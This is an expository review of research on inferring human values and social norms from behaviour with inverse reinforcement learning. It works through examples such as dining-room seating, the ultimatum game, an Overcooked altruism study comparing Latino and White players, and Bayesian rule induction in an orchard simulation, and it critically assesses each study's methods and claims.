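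An observer who makes wrong assumptions about how people choose can infer the wrong values. For example, suppose someone gives up a treat worth 1 today and gets something worth 1.5 in return tomorrow. An observer who assumes that people value tomorrow's rewards at half of today's will count the return as 0.75 and conclude that this person likes giving. An observer who assumes 90% will count it as 1.35 and see a worthwhile exchange. An observer who doesn't know that anything comes back will also infer a liking for giving. That mistake would be easy to make among the Bandongo farmers, who keep track of debts. In a 2024 follow-up, Skalse and Abate found that even very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

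### Why norms make the problem harder

When a norm is involved, the same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose a treat is worth 2 more to someone who keeps it than to someone who gives it away. Something else must then add 0.61 to the value of sharing to produce the first group's figure of −1.39. People may enjoy sharing, or they may want to avoid being told off. Both explanations predict the same behaviour when somebody is watching. When nobody is watching, people who enjoy sharing will still share 20% of the time, but those who fear being told off will share only about 12%.

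People may also share out of habit. If they pass on every fifth treat because they always have, they will probably do the same when the treats are twice as big. The algorithm will still produce a value for *r*, but that value will not describe what anyone wants.

Or they may have had nobody to share with. If the chooser was alone at the table in half of the recorded choices, the group shared in 40% of the choices where it could, and *r* is about −0.41 instead of −1.39. As with the Ik hunters, a norm can itself deprive people of the opportunity.

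An agent that only has to predict tomorrow's lunch can ignore these distinctions, because they don't affect the prediction as long as nothing changes. It needs them in a new situation, such as a meal without staff. An agent that ignores them could pass every test in the original dining room and then fail in the lounge next door.

### Varied situations and added assumptions

The most direct remedy is to observe people in situations where the competing explanations predict different things. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested how much this helps. They simulated players of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Each simulated proposer combined its own values, which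 balanced wealth against fairness, with a norm that it inferred from the responders' replies:

demand = *v* × demand based on own values + (1 − *v*) × demand based on the norm

The proposer estimated the norm as the midpoint between the highest demand that responders had accepted and the lowest they had rejected. A demand of 600 might come from a proposer who ignores the norm and wants 600, or from one who wants 700, believes the norm is 500 and gives the two equal weight. If the norm rises to 540, the first proposer will still demand 600, but the second will demand 620.

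The researchers wrote a program that used this formula to test about 19,000 combinations of values and weights for each proposer. With four or fewer rounds of data, an average of 69 combinations explained a proposer's behaviour equally well. With more rounds, still only about 60% of cases had a single best explanation.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let the program intervene after ten rounds of observation. In one version, it took the responder's role and accepted or rejected demands to shift the proposer's idea of the norm outside the range already observed. This took about eight extra rounds and raised the share of cases with a single best explanation from 57% to 87%. In another version, it asked what the proposer would demand next if an earlier reply had been different. This reached 84% with about two questions.

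No people took part in these tests, and the researchers doubt that people could easily answer such hypothetical questions. The researchers had adjusted the simulated players to fit 5,950 real demands and replies, but the fit was loose. By the tenth round, simulated proposers were demanding 647 on average, compared with 584 for people. The program also had an exact model of how the proposers made decisions, yet it still could not find a unique explanation for many of them. This suggests that watching real people will leave at least as much doubt.

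Another remedy is to assume more about the structure of people's rewards, and to check those assumptions where possible. An observer could estimate *β* from a choice with an obvious answer, such as taking one treat or two when nobody else is affected. If the second treat is worth 1 and people take it 88% of the time, *β* is about 2. If they take it 73% of the time, *β* is about 1. With an estimate for each group, the observer could make a fairer comparison of the groups' attitudes to sharing. This works only if a second treat is worth the same to both groups and people are as consistent about sharing as they are about treats. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that data can never replace all of them.

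### Separating prohibitions from preferences

Norms often prohibit things, and prohibitions are awkward to represent with a reward function. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that people's ordinary aims are known and looks for prohibitions that would explain why they pass up better ways to achieve them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) combines this idea with the maximum entropy model.

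Take the two free chairs in the dining room, one 2 metres away and the other 6. Suppose that residents want to walk as little as possible and that each metre costs 1 unit of reward. Without any prohibition, the chance that a resident walks to the far chair is

exp(−6) / (exp(−2) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.018

or about 1 in 56. The chance that three residents in a row do so is about 1 in 170,000. If there is a rule against taking the near chair, the far one is the only option, and the chance is 1. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds prohibitions one at a time. Each time, it chooses the one that excludes the most behaviour that the model expected but nobody showed, and it stops when a further prohibition would improve the explanation very little.

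An agent can then follow the prohibitions while pursuing its own goals. A robot does not get tired, so it has no reason to copy the residents' dislike of walking, but it still should not block Mark's chair. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to learn constraints in more complex simulated settings. They found that the constraints also worked for agents whose bodies or goals differed from the demonstrator's.

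The approach requires knowing people's aims in advance. If the residents walked to the far chair because it is next to the window, or because the near chair was broken, the algorithm would wrongly infer a rule against using the near one. A strict prohibition also gives any violation a probability of zero, so a single lapse by one resident would count as proof that no rule exists. Bayesian methods for inferring rules can allow for such lapses.

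### What a value means and how much it weighs

Two groups may behave differently because they care about different things, or because they mean different things by the same word. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn the two separately in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. They start with a list of values, such as efficiency and sustainability. A value's grounding is its meaning in a particular setting, expressed as a reward function that scores actions by how well they serve the value. An agent's value system is the set of weights it gives to these values. The researchers assume that people in a society largely agree on the groundings but differ in their weights. If so, an agent that has learned the groundings from some people only needs to learn the weights of each new person it meets.

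They illustrate the idea with two routes for a car journey:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The city route is quicker but burns more fuel. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability will still take the highway, because the fuel it saves outweighs the small amount of time it adds. An observer who saw only this choice might wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability. The weights also depend on the units the groundings use to measure each value, so "twice as important" means little unless those units are specified.

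The researchers learn the groundings from comparisons, in which an expert judges how much better one course of action serves a particular value than another. They do not rely on watching people's best behaviour, because if someone always chooses option *a* over *b* and *c*, an observer learns nothing about whether *b* is better than *c*. A neural network for each value learns to reproduce the expert's judgements. With the groundings fixed, Wulfmeier and colleagues' form of maximum entropy IRL finds the weights from an agent's behaviour.

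This framework does not represent norms explicitly, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest including their effects in the description of the environment. Breaking a norm would then lead, with some probability, to the agent being caught and punished. This helps separate what people like from what they do for fear of punishment. However, the observer has to know how likely people are to be caught, and on Skalse and Abate's analysis, errors about this kind of fact can seriously distort the values that IRL infers.

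The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against proximity, meaning saving lives at all costs. Evacuating people always served proximity if anyone was left to evacuate, but it served professionalism less well as the fire grew. The algorithm learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons. It then recovered the weights of six kinds of firefighter almost exactly, estimating 0.401 and 0.601, for example, for an agent whose true weights were 0.4 and 0.6. The learned value systems also ranked more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs of action sequences correctly.

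In the other simulation, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm reproduced their routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. One kind of driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same choices, as in the sharing example. In a city where the fast roads burned more fuel, an agent with the estimated weights might well choose differently from the driver it learned from.

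Inferring values was also easier in both simulations than it would be from real observation. The simulated agents acted only on the listed values, and the researchers calculated how often each agent would visit each state from its true policy, not from a limited number of recorded trips. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data.

### Finding groups within a society

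Most communities contain people with different priorities, so a single set of weights can fit everyone poorly. An earlier paper by members of the same team, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), looks for subgroups in a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The algorithm assigned each person to the group whose weights best predicted that person's choices, adjusted each group's weights to fit its members, and repeated these steps.

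With three groups, the algorithm found about 262 people who cared mainly about comfort, 88 who cared mainly about time and 38 who cared mainly about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were almost twice as common in the cost group. The algorithm had not used the purpose of the journey, so this is some evidence that the groups are real. However, using three groups instead of a single set of weights only modestly increased the share of people's choices accounted for, from 80.7% to 84.5%.

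When an algorithm learns what a value means as well as how much weight to give it, the definition can end up accounting for choices that the weights should explain. This may have happened with the single set of weights, which put virtually everything on comfort. The researchers had defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and shorter waits between trains, and had let the algorithm decide the remaining 28% of cases. They suspect that in those cases it labelled whatever people had chosen as comfortable. If so, the finding that people value comfort does little more than restate their choices.

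In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues extended the search for groups to tasks that involve a sequence of decisions. They first tried the earlier approach, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In the firefighter simulation, it predicted 91.5% of the simulated agents' preferences in comparisons not used in training, but policies trained on its learned rewards were incompetent. A reward function can evidently rank recorded behaviour quite well and still guide an agent poorly, because the agent will get into situations that the records do not cover.

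In the new version, the algorithm keeps asking questions while it learns to act. It shows the simulated agents examples of the behaviour that its current estimates produce, and asks which they prefer overall and which better serves each value. This raised the share of preferences it predicted correctly to 96.8%, and the resulting policies were close to optimal. The society contained 15 agents with five different value systems, but the algorithm found only four groups in 80% of its runs. In a harder simulation, in which a car balanced achievement, safety and comfort, 28 agents had 14 different value systems, and the algorithm summarised them in four to six groups. It still predicted about 91% of their preferences. It was much less successful at learning what comfort meant, agreeing with the agents in about 75% of comparisons.

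The same need for questions limits what an agent could learn just by watching a dining room. People would have to tell it many times which of two courses of action is more considerate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they will have to reduce the number of questions before anyone can use the method in the real world.

The assumption of shared meanings is also most doubtful where local norms differ most. Both the 2025 paper and the 2026 article on individual agents warn that it may fail in multicultural societies. The article gives the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. In some Congolese villages, BaYaka foragers let anyone ask for a share, while Bandongo farmers keep track of debts. An algorithm that pooled both peoples' judgements of fairness might learn an average that neither would accept. It would then treat them as caring about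 fairness to different degrees, when they may care about it equally.

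## Learning altruism from two groups of players

Many tests of IRL use simulated people, whose true values the researchers already know. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 300 real people. They recorded Latino and White Americans playing a cooking game, trained one agent on each group's play, and checked whether each agent learned its group's average willingness to help another player. They then tested whether the result held in new kitchens and in a game about money.

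An earlier version, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), made broader claims. It called a universal moral code for AI "difficult or even impossible" and proposed that an agent should acquire the moral, ethical and cultural codes of the community it works in. The published version calls a universal code only "challenging", and its title mentions altruistic values instead of human value systems. The narrower wording better fits the experiment, which measured one kind of helping in one game.

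### A kitchen with two unequal halves

The game was a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. To earn 10 points, a chef had to put three onions in a pot, fetch a bowl, fill it with soup and carry it to a delivery counter. The screen showed both chefs' scores and the time left.

The two chefs have to stay in their own halves of the kitchen. The onion store is close to the stove on the left, but the chef on the right has to walk much farther for each onion. The chef on the left can leave an onion for the other chef on a square between the halves, called the cooperation bridge. The store never runs out, so giving away an onion doesn't leave the chef on the left short, but it takes time that the chef could have spent making soup.

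Each person played three 60-second rounds. A program controlled the other chef, but the players did not know this.

| Round | Player's side | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Cooked, and called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed |
| 2 | Right | Left onions on the bridge for half of the players, and never shared with the rest |
| 3 | Left | The same as in Round 1 |

Round 1 measured how much people helped before anyone had helped them. Comparing it with Round 3 showed whether receiving help changed their behaviour.

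### How much people shared

In Round 1, the 190 White players shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and the 110 Latino players shared 0.24. The difference, one extra onion for every ten soups, was statistically significant (F = 11.81, p < 0.001). Joseph writes that altruistic responses were "far more pronounced" among the Latino players, which is too strong for a gap of that size between two groups that overlapped heavily. The Latino players also tended to share more in Round 3, but the difference was no longer significant.

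Players whose partner had left onions for them in Round 2 shared about twice as much in Round 3 as in Round 1 (F = 26.89, p < 0.0001), while those who had met the selfish bot hardly changed (F = 0.61, p = 0.44). One minute with a generous partner changed people's behaviour by an amount comparable to the average difference between the groups. These players may have been returning a favour. They may also have taken the bot's behaviour as a sign of how people play this game, in which case they picked up a local norm within a minute.

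It is less clear that the difference in Round 1 reflects a norm. Nobody in the game could protest or show approval, and the players never met other members of their group. The recordings are descriptive in the sense used for the littered garage, because they show what players did but not what they thought others should do. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine players' beliefs or intentions.

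The researchers paid most players a flat $2 for about ten minutes, so helping lowered a player's score but not their pay. They suggest that this may have widened the gap between the groups, and that paying per soup could change the gap. The direction of that change is hard to guess, because the children House and colleagues tested differed between societies mainly when giving meant keeping less for themselves.

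The White group also had a higher proportion of women (77.9%, compared with 51.8% of the Latino group), and men shared more than women in Round 1. Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect of sex as about 10%, and as double the difference between the cultural groups. If they mean double the raw difference, or 0.2 onions per soup, the unequal sex ratio alone would produce a gap of about 0.05 (0.2 × 0.26), half of what they observed. If they mean 0.1 onions per soup, it would produce about a quarter of the observed gap. They report that the Latino players were still significantly more helpful after controlling for age, sex and political orientation.

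The two groups also differed in their politics. About 55% of the Latino players placed themselves on the left and 21% in the centre, compared with 43% and 41% of the White players. Among people who had received help, those on the left shared more in Round 3 than those in the centre. The researchers calculated that they would need 205 people of each political leaning to study this properly, but they had between 58 and 141.

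### Training the agents

The researchers trained the agents only on Round 1. They cut each recording into traces, which began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it on the bridge or in the pot. They removed the moments when the player stood still. This gave them 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge and counted as altruistic.

Altruistic traces make up 16% of the total, which seems too high given the players' averages. A soup takes three onions, so a player who shares 0.24 onions per soup gives away only about 7% of the onions, and one who shares 0.14 gives away about 4%. Oliveira and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Some players may have given away onions without finishing any soup, so they contributed traces but had no meaningful number of onions per soup. In any case, someone who gave away ten onions contributed ten altruistic traces, so the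 agents learned from all of a group's onions pooled together, not from an average across its players.

The researchers made four datasets from the traces. One contained all the altruistic traces and another all the non-altruistic ones, whichever group the player belonged to. These two served as extremes for comparison. The other two contained all the traces from Latino players and all those from White players. For each dataset, they trained a reward function with the neural-network form of maximum entropy IRL. The network received 18 numbers describing the situation:

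| Feature | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the agent is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove, with an onion in hand | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether the agent has an onion | 1 |
| Whether the other agent has an onion | 1 |

The list leaves out the bot's calls for help, the scores and the time left. A group might have a norm of helping when somebody asks, or helping whoever is behind, but these agents had no direct way to learn either. They could only learn that some positions of chefs and onions are better than others. Oliveira and colleagues also say they fine-tuned the features partly based on training results. This is common in engineering, but it means they may have kept features because those features gave the expected answer.

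The paper does not report adjusting the traces for sex or politics. The agent trained on Latino players therefore learned from a group that was nearly half male, while the other agent's group was 22% male. Some of the apparent cultural difference between the agents may be a difference between men and women.

According to San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), the researchers want culturally attuned AI to recognise context and stay flexible rather than categorise individuals. This experiment does not yet show how to do that, because each agent learned a single reward function for everyone with the same label and could not tell a generous White player from a selfish one.

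### The sharing ratio

To compare the four reward functions, Oliveira and colleagues defined a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward along a sharing path / average reward along a cooking path

For a path *τ* with *n* steps, the average reward is

ART(*τ*, *rf*) = (1/*n*) × Σ norm(*rf*(*t*))

Here *rf*(*t*) is the learned function's reward for step *t*, and norm rescales rewards so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose the steps on the way to the bridge score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and those on the way to the pot score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so the sharing ratio is 0.5.

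The agent trained on altruistic traces had the highest ratio, followed by the agents trained on Latino players, on White players and on non-altruistic traces. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, because walking to the bridge and walking to the pot share features, such as the agent holding an onion.

Oliveira and colleagues write that a higher ratio means the agent behaves more altruistically, but this does not follow from the formula. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, not average reward per step. Suppose that sharing takes three steps with an average reward of 0.6, and cooking takes five steps with an average of 0.5. The sharing ratio is 1.2, which seems to favour sharing, but cooking earns a higher total, 2.5 compared with 1.8. The agent's choice will depend on what it can do with the two steps it saves by sharing.

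Counting the onions each agent gave away would avoid this problem. According to the University of Washington, the agent trained on Latino players gave away more onions when it played the game. The published article supports this with sharing ratios and a few example paths, not a count.

The reward functions learned from both groups put a high value on having onions in the pot, which is what the game rewards. The function learned from Latino players put more value on an onion lying on the bridge, and on the other chef having an onion, than the function learned from White players did. On a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino function and 0.08 in the White one.

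Oliveira and colleagues see such numbers as an advantage of their method because people can inspect them to find out why an agent behaves as it does. That would be useful, but a neural network does not have a single weight for each feature. The reward for an onion in the other chef's hands may depend on where everyone is standing, and the researchers do not explain how they reduced this to one number.

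This number is also a doubtful measure of how much players like giving. Each trace stops when the player lets go of the onion, so a gift normally reaches the other chef's hands only after the trace has ended. An onion that the other chef holds during a trace may be an earlier gift or one the chef fetched from the store on the right. The value of an onion on the bridge is easier to interpret, because a player has to put it there.

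Repeating the same training might also produce different numbers. Neural networks usually start from random weights, and many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so two runs on identical data may end with different values. Oliveira and colleagues describe one reward function for each dataset and do not say whether the results varied between training runs. The Latino agent was more altruistic than the White one, as expected from the human results, but with only two groups this would happen half the time by chance.

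They could check this by training on each group ten or twenty times and comparing the spread of results within each group with the gap between groups. They could also shuffle the group labels, so each group is a random mix of Latino and White players, and see how often a gap as large as the one between 0.08 and 0.27 appears.

### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues tested a modest form of transfer within a community. They used the reward functions from the original kitchen, without further training, in six new kitchens where they had moved the player, the onion store and the counters. In three of them, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it, as in the original kitchen. In two it took more steps, and in one about the same number.

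The agent trained on Latino players had the higher sharing ratio in all six kitchens. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the original kitchen and in the three where sharing took fewer steps. This makes sense, since people often help more when helping is easy.

The six results all point in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because the researchers compared the same two reward functions every time. If one function gives more reward for an onion on the bridge, it will tend to score sharing more highly in any kitchen with a bridge. The test does show that the difference persists when the floor plan changes. It might not have, because six of the 18 numbers describe positions.

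No people played in the new kitchens, so the test cannot show whether Latino and White players would differ there as the agents did, or whether either group would share less when the bridge was farther away. Agents can preserve a difference between two groups and still be wrong about both. Similarly, a care robot might learn who sits where in the dining room and use that to predict where residents sit in the lounge, without anyone checking where they actually sit.

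### Keep or donate

The second transfer test involved money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, an agent chose whether to keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The rules were as follows:

| | AI agent | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 5 | 2 |
| Expenses at each step | 1 (80% of the time) or 2 (20%) | The same |
| Salary on each payday | 5, 10 or 15 | 2 |
| Steps between paydays | 6, 8 or 10 | The same |

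On average, the AI agent earns about 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has almost nothing to spare. The other agent earns about 0.25 and spends 1.2, so it is nearly always short of money. Even if the AI agent donates nothing, it runs out of money before the first payday, because it starts with 5 units, spends at least one per step and is first paid after six steps.

The learned reward functions have no features for money, so the researchers translated them by hand. They changed "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". They kept the learned values and added a penalty of −1 for running out of money. Each agent then learned a policy by playing 100,000 practice episodes.

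A simplified calculation shows how the values lead to different behaviour. Let *w* be the value of the other agent having money. Suppose that donating a unit keeps the other agent out of poverty for one step, which is worth *w*. Suppose also that there is a probability *p* that the AI agent will later miss that unit and spend one step with nothing. It would then lose the reward of 1 for having money and pay the penalty of 1, a total loss of 2. Donating is worthwhile if

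*w* > 2*p*

so the agent should donate whenever *p* is below *w*/2:

| Reward function | *w* | Donates if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 0% |
| White | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50% |

An agent with a larger *w* accepts a greater risk of hardship to help the other agent. Any agent with a positive *w* should give more when it has plenty and the other has nothing.

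In 100 episodes of the full simulation, the agent with the Latino values donated more often than the one with the White values. In example episodes, the agents tended to give more when they were well off and the other agent's money had run out. The agent with the Latino values still donated more often when the researchers doubled the length of the episodes or changed the probabilities of the expenses. The error bars show how much behaviour varied between episodes with fixed reward values, so they don't measure the uncertainty in the 0.27 and the 0.08.

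The result shows that a reward function can produce sensible behaviour in a game that looks nothing like the one it came from. However, only one number per agent, *w*, came from the human players and differed between the groups. The value of having money for oneself was 1 for everyone, and the researchers chose the penalty. An agent with a *w* of 0.27 can be expected to donate more than one with a *w* of 0.08, wherever those numbers came from.

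Most of the transfer therefore happened when the researchers decided to treat an onion like money. Oliveira and colleagues say they did this by hand, and they warn that hand-made features can introduce bias. They describe onions as an example of a limited resource, but the kitchen has an unlimited supply. A player who shares an onion gives up time, while the agent in the money game gives up money. An onion in the pot is also an odd match for savings, because it has already been put toward a soup. The feature "agent has onion" would have been a more literal match.

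People may not treat time and money alike. Someone may spend ten seconds helping a stranger but refuse to give away a coin when short of cash. No people played the money game, so there is no evidence of how Latino and White people would play it. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running that experiment, and say a mismatch would mean the AI is culturally misaligned. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local form of gift-giving, so even a game's description can affect how people play.

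Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that he and his colleagues think their demonstrations would scale with a larger and more varied set of data from each culture. More data would make estimates like 0.08 and 0.27 more precise, but would not by itself show which features of one situation correspond to those of another. People had to supply those correspondences. Oliveira and colleagues list finding features that work across many tasks as a problem for future research.

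### Copying as a baseline

Oliveira and colleagues argue that learning a reward function through IRL has an advantage over copying behaviour, because the same features can appear in new situations. They concede that an agent trained by supervised learning to copy each group would also reproduce the group's average behaviour in the original kitchen.

Their argument is reasonable in principle, but they did not train a copying agent for comparison. Such agents usually learn by behaviour cloning, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes as learning a direct mapping from observations to actions. The researchers in that study also used Overcooked, and they collected new human games when they designed four new kitchens. A cloned agent may well need such games, because the right action at a given spot can change when the layout changes.

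Cloning can also fail for reasons that have little to do with values. In a widely used set of human Overcooked games, 58% of the actions are "do nothing", according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024). Agents cloned from these games mostly stand in one place. Oliveira and colleagues removed the moments when players stood still, so a clone trained on their traces would avoid at least this problem.

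An even simpler copier would have been informative. Suppose that a program records what proportion of its onions a group gives away, and then gives away the same proportion itself, at random. It has no reward function, and it leaves the walking to ordinary route-finding. With the same hand-made translation from onions to money, it could also play the donation game:

| Test | Agents with learned rewards | Simple copier |
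|---|---|---|
| Original kitchen | Latino agent more altruistic | Same order |
| Six new kitchens | Same order, with a stronger preference for sharing where it takes fewer steps | Same order, with the same rate in every kitchen |
| Keep or donate | Same order, with more giving when the agent is rich and the other poor | Same order, with the same rate whatever the balances |

The copier would put the groups in the right order in every test as long as the Latino players gave away a larger share of their onions. The main result in each test, the order of the agents, is therefore not evidence that IRL learned anything beyond an average rate of sharing.

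A reward function predicts how much less people will share when the bridge is farther away, while the copier predicts no change. If Oliveira and colleagues had asked a few dozen people from each group to play in the new kitchens, they could have seen which prediction was closer. If people shared at nearly the same rate everywhere, copying would have been enough, and the reward function might even have done worse.

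### Generosity or indifference to points

A reward function might predict behaviour perfectly in every kitchen and still be wrong about people's motives. Players can share an onion because they care about the other chef or because they care little about their own score. The second motive is plausible here because the points were worth no money.

The table of learned values shows only how much players value the other chef's onions relative to their own, because it sets the value of one's own onions at 1 for both groups. Suppose that one player values an onion in their own pot at 1 and an onion for the other chef at 0.27, and that another player values them at 0.30 and 0.08. Both value the other chef's onion at about 27% of their own, so they look the same in the table, even though the first cares more than three times as much about the other chef. In a game about money, the second player might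 care much more about their own share, and would then donate much less than the table suggests.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how to separate people's concern for others from their own wants. Like Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, they assume that people add a weighted share of others' rewards to their own. They call this weight a person's altruism level, and it can be negative for someone who enjoys harming others. Several combinations of wants and altruism generally explain a single pair's behaviour equally well, but a wrong combination that fits someone's behaviour with one partner will fail with another. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover the altruism levels exactly by watching each player in two sufficiently different groups, if the players behave as the model assumes.

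The researchers tested the idea in their own version of Overcooked, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver soup, one wanted to cook, and one wanted to do both. All were either selfish or slightly hostile. After 1,000 recordings of a single pair, the algorithm's error about what the chefs wanted was 0.225, on a scale where random guessing would score 1. With the same number of recordings spread over all three pairs, the error fell to 0.016.

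The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism to various levels. The partner that had learned from all three pairs was helpful when the researchers wanted it to be, although no chef had shown it helpful behaviour. With a rival method that had learned from one pair, turning up the altruism did not help the remaining chef and sometimes did harm, because an agent that is wrong about what people want can hurt them when it tries to help.

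The model may be too simple for real players. It assumes a person's altruism does not depend on the partner, but people in Oliveira and colleagues' study became more generous after someone was generous to them. The simulated chefs also knew what their partners wanted, while strangers in an online game can only guess.

Still, the idea could be tested with the Round 2 recordings, which Oliveira and colleagues did not use for training. In that round, people worked on the far side of the kitchen, where they had little opportunity to help and could mostly just cook for themselves. If the Latino players tried as hard for points there as the White players did, indifference to points would be a poor explanation for their extra sharing in Round 1. The data are public, so others could check.

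## Inferring explicit rules from compliance and violation

A player who leaves an onion for another chef may enjoy helping, or may believe that players ought to help. A single reward function merges the two motives. Another approach assumes that people pursue their own wants within rules that the whole community shares. Because only the wants differ from person to person, an agent can begin to separate them from the rules by watching several people. A resident who walks past a free chair may just prefer to sit by the window, but if residents with quite different tastes all walk past it, there is probably a rule against sitting there.

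People seem to reason in a similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about two short scenes. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table in a restaurant with a tray-return station, and another customer either asks the diner to return it or says nothing. Participants thought a norm of returning trays less likely once the diner had left the tray, and more likely again if the other customer objected. They compared participants' judgements with calculations based on norms, desires or both. In the second scene, about littering, the calculation using both correlated at 0.93 with participants' average judgements, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. In the tray scene, desires alone did just as well as both, so the evidence for including norms comes mostly from the littering scene.

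Early programs for inferring norms relied on signals that someone had broken one. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a method that infers norms by observing agents who comply with them, and extends it to agents who occasionally violate them.

### Rules written as conditions

The fullest version of the approach comes from Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. They start from a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act in a changing world and each has its own reward function. They add a list of possible norms, each of which classifies an agent's conduct so far as compliance or violation. Every agent has a degree of belief in each norm and a cost that it attaches to breaking one. In this norm-augmented Markov game, an agent maximises

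own reward − Σ P(norm) × cost of breaking it

where the sum runs over the norms that the agent has just broken. The researchers set the cost themselves, so their agents comply without anyone having to punish them.

The test world is a small orchard in Melting Pot, DeepMind's simulator for groups of agents. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

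A prohibition combines an action with an outcome, as in "do not move onto a square if it holds an apple and belongs to someone else." An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as in "if you look like a cleaner and more than 30% of the river is dirty, clean it within 20 steps." Neither rule mentions a particular square or agent, so a newcomer can apply both anywhere in the orchard.

The researchers give the newcomer 68 candidate rules, which they generated by combining features and thresholds. Some are sensible, and others are odd, such as "if you're facing east, don't move".

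### Planning under the rules

Most of the time, an agent looks for the most rewarding actions, with a penalty for breaking prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops its current activity, plans how to reach the required goal, and then resumes what it was doing. It does not plan for obligations that may arise later, so a cleaner might leave the river just before it needs cleaning.

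An agent that is unsure of the rules can obey only those it considers at least 95% probable. Alternatively, it can draw a set of rules at random according to its beliefs, obey them for a while and draw again, so that it also tries out rules it is unsure of.

The newcomer uses the same planning method to interpret other agents. It assumes that they all know the rules, follow the same ones and otherwise do what is best for themselves. These assumptions mean it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the rules, but they will mislead it if the others are also still learning.

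### Ten apples left alone

Suppose that a newcomer wonders whether there is a rule against taking a neighbour's apples. It begins with a probability of 5%, as Oldenburg and Tan's agents do. This is its prior, and the probability after an observation is its posterior. The newcomer assumes that a passer-by leaves an apple with probability

P(leave) = 1 / (1 + exp(*v* − *c*))

where *v* is how much more the passer-by would gain by taking the apple than by leaving it, and *c* is the cost of breaking the rule, or 0 if there is no rule. Let *v* be 0, so that people would take half of the apples if they were free to. If breaking the rule costs 3, they leave about 95% of them.

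Leaving an apple alone is therefore 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't, so the newcomer multiplies the odds of the rule by 1.9 for each apple left alone. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 0.053. After five apples they are 1.30, a probability of 57%. After ten they are about 32, a probability of 97%, and an agent with a threshold of 95% starts to comply.

If somebody then takes an apple, the odds that the rule exists fall to a tenth of what they were, because 0.05/0.5 is 0.1. The probability drops from 97% to 76%, and about four more people have to leave apples alone to restore it. A single violation would rule out one of Scobee and Sastry's strict prohibitions, but this rule is still probable after one.

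Now suppose that hardly anyone wants the apples, and let *v* be −4. People then leave 98.2% of them without a rule and 99.9% with one, so the newcomer learns almost nothing:

| Apples left alone | Probability of the rule if people would otherwise take half | Probability if hardly anyone wants them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 57% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 97% | 5.9% |

The newcomer infers a rule from seeing people pass up something they want. Alcaraz finds that another method cannot distinguish a norm from a convenience, so it could mistake people's habit of taking the lift to the tenth floor for an obligation. A newcomer that models people's wants avoids this error because it expects them to take the lift even without a rule.

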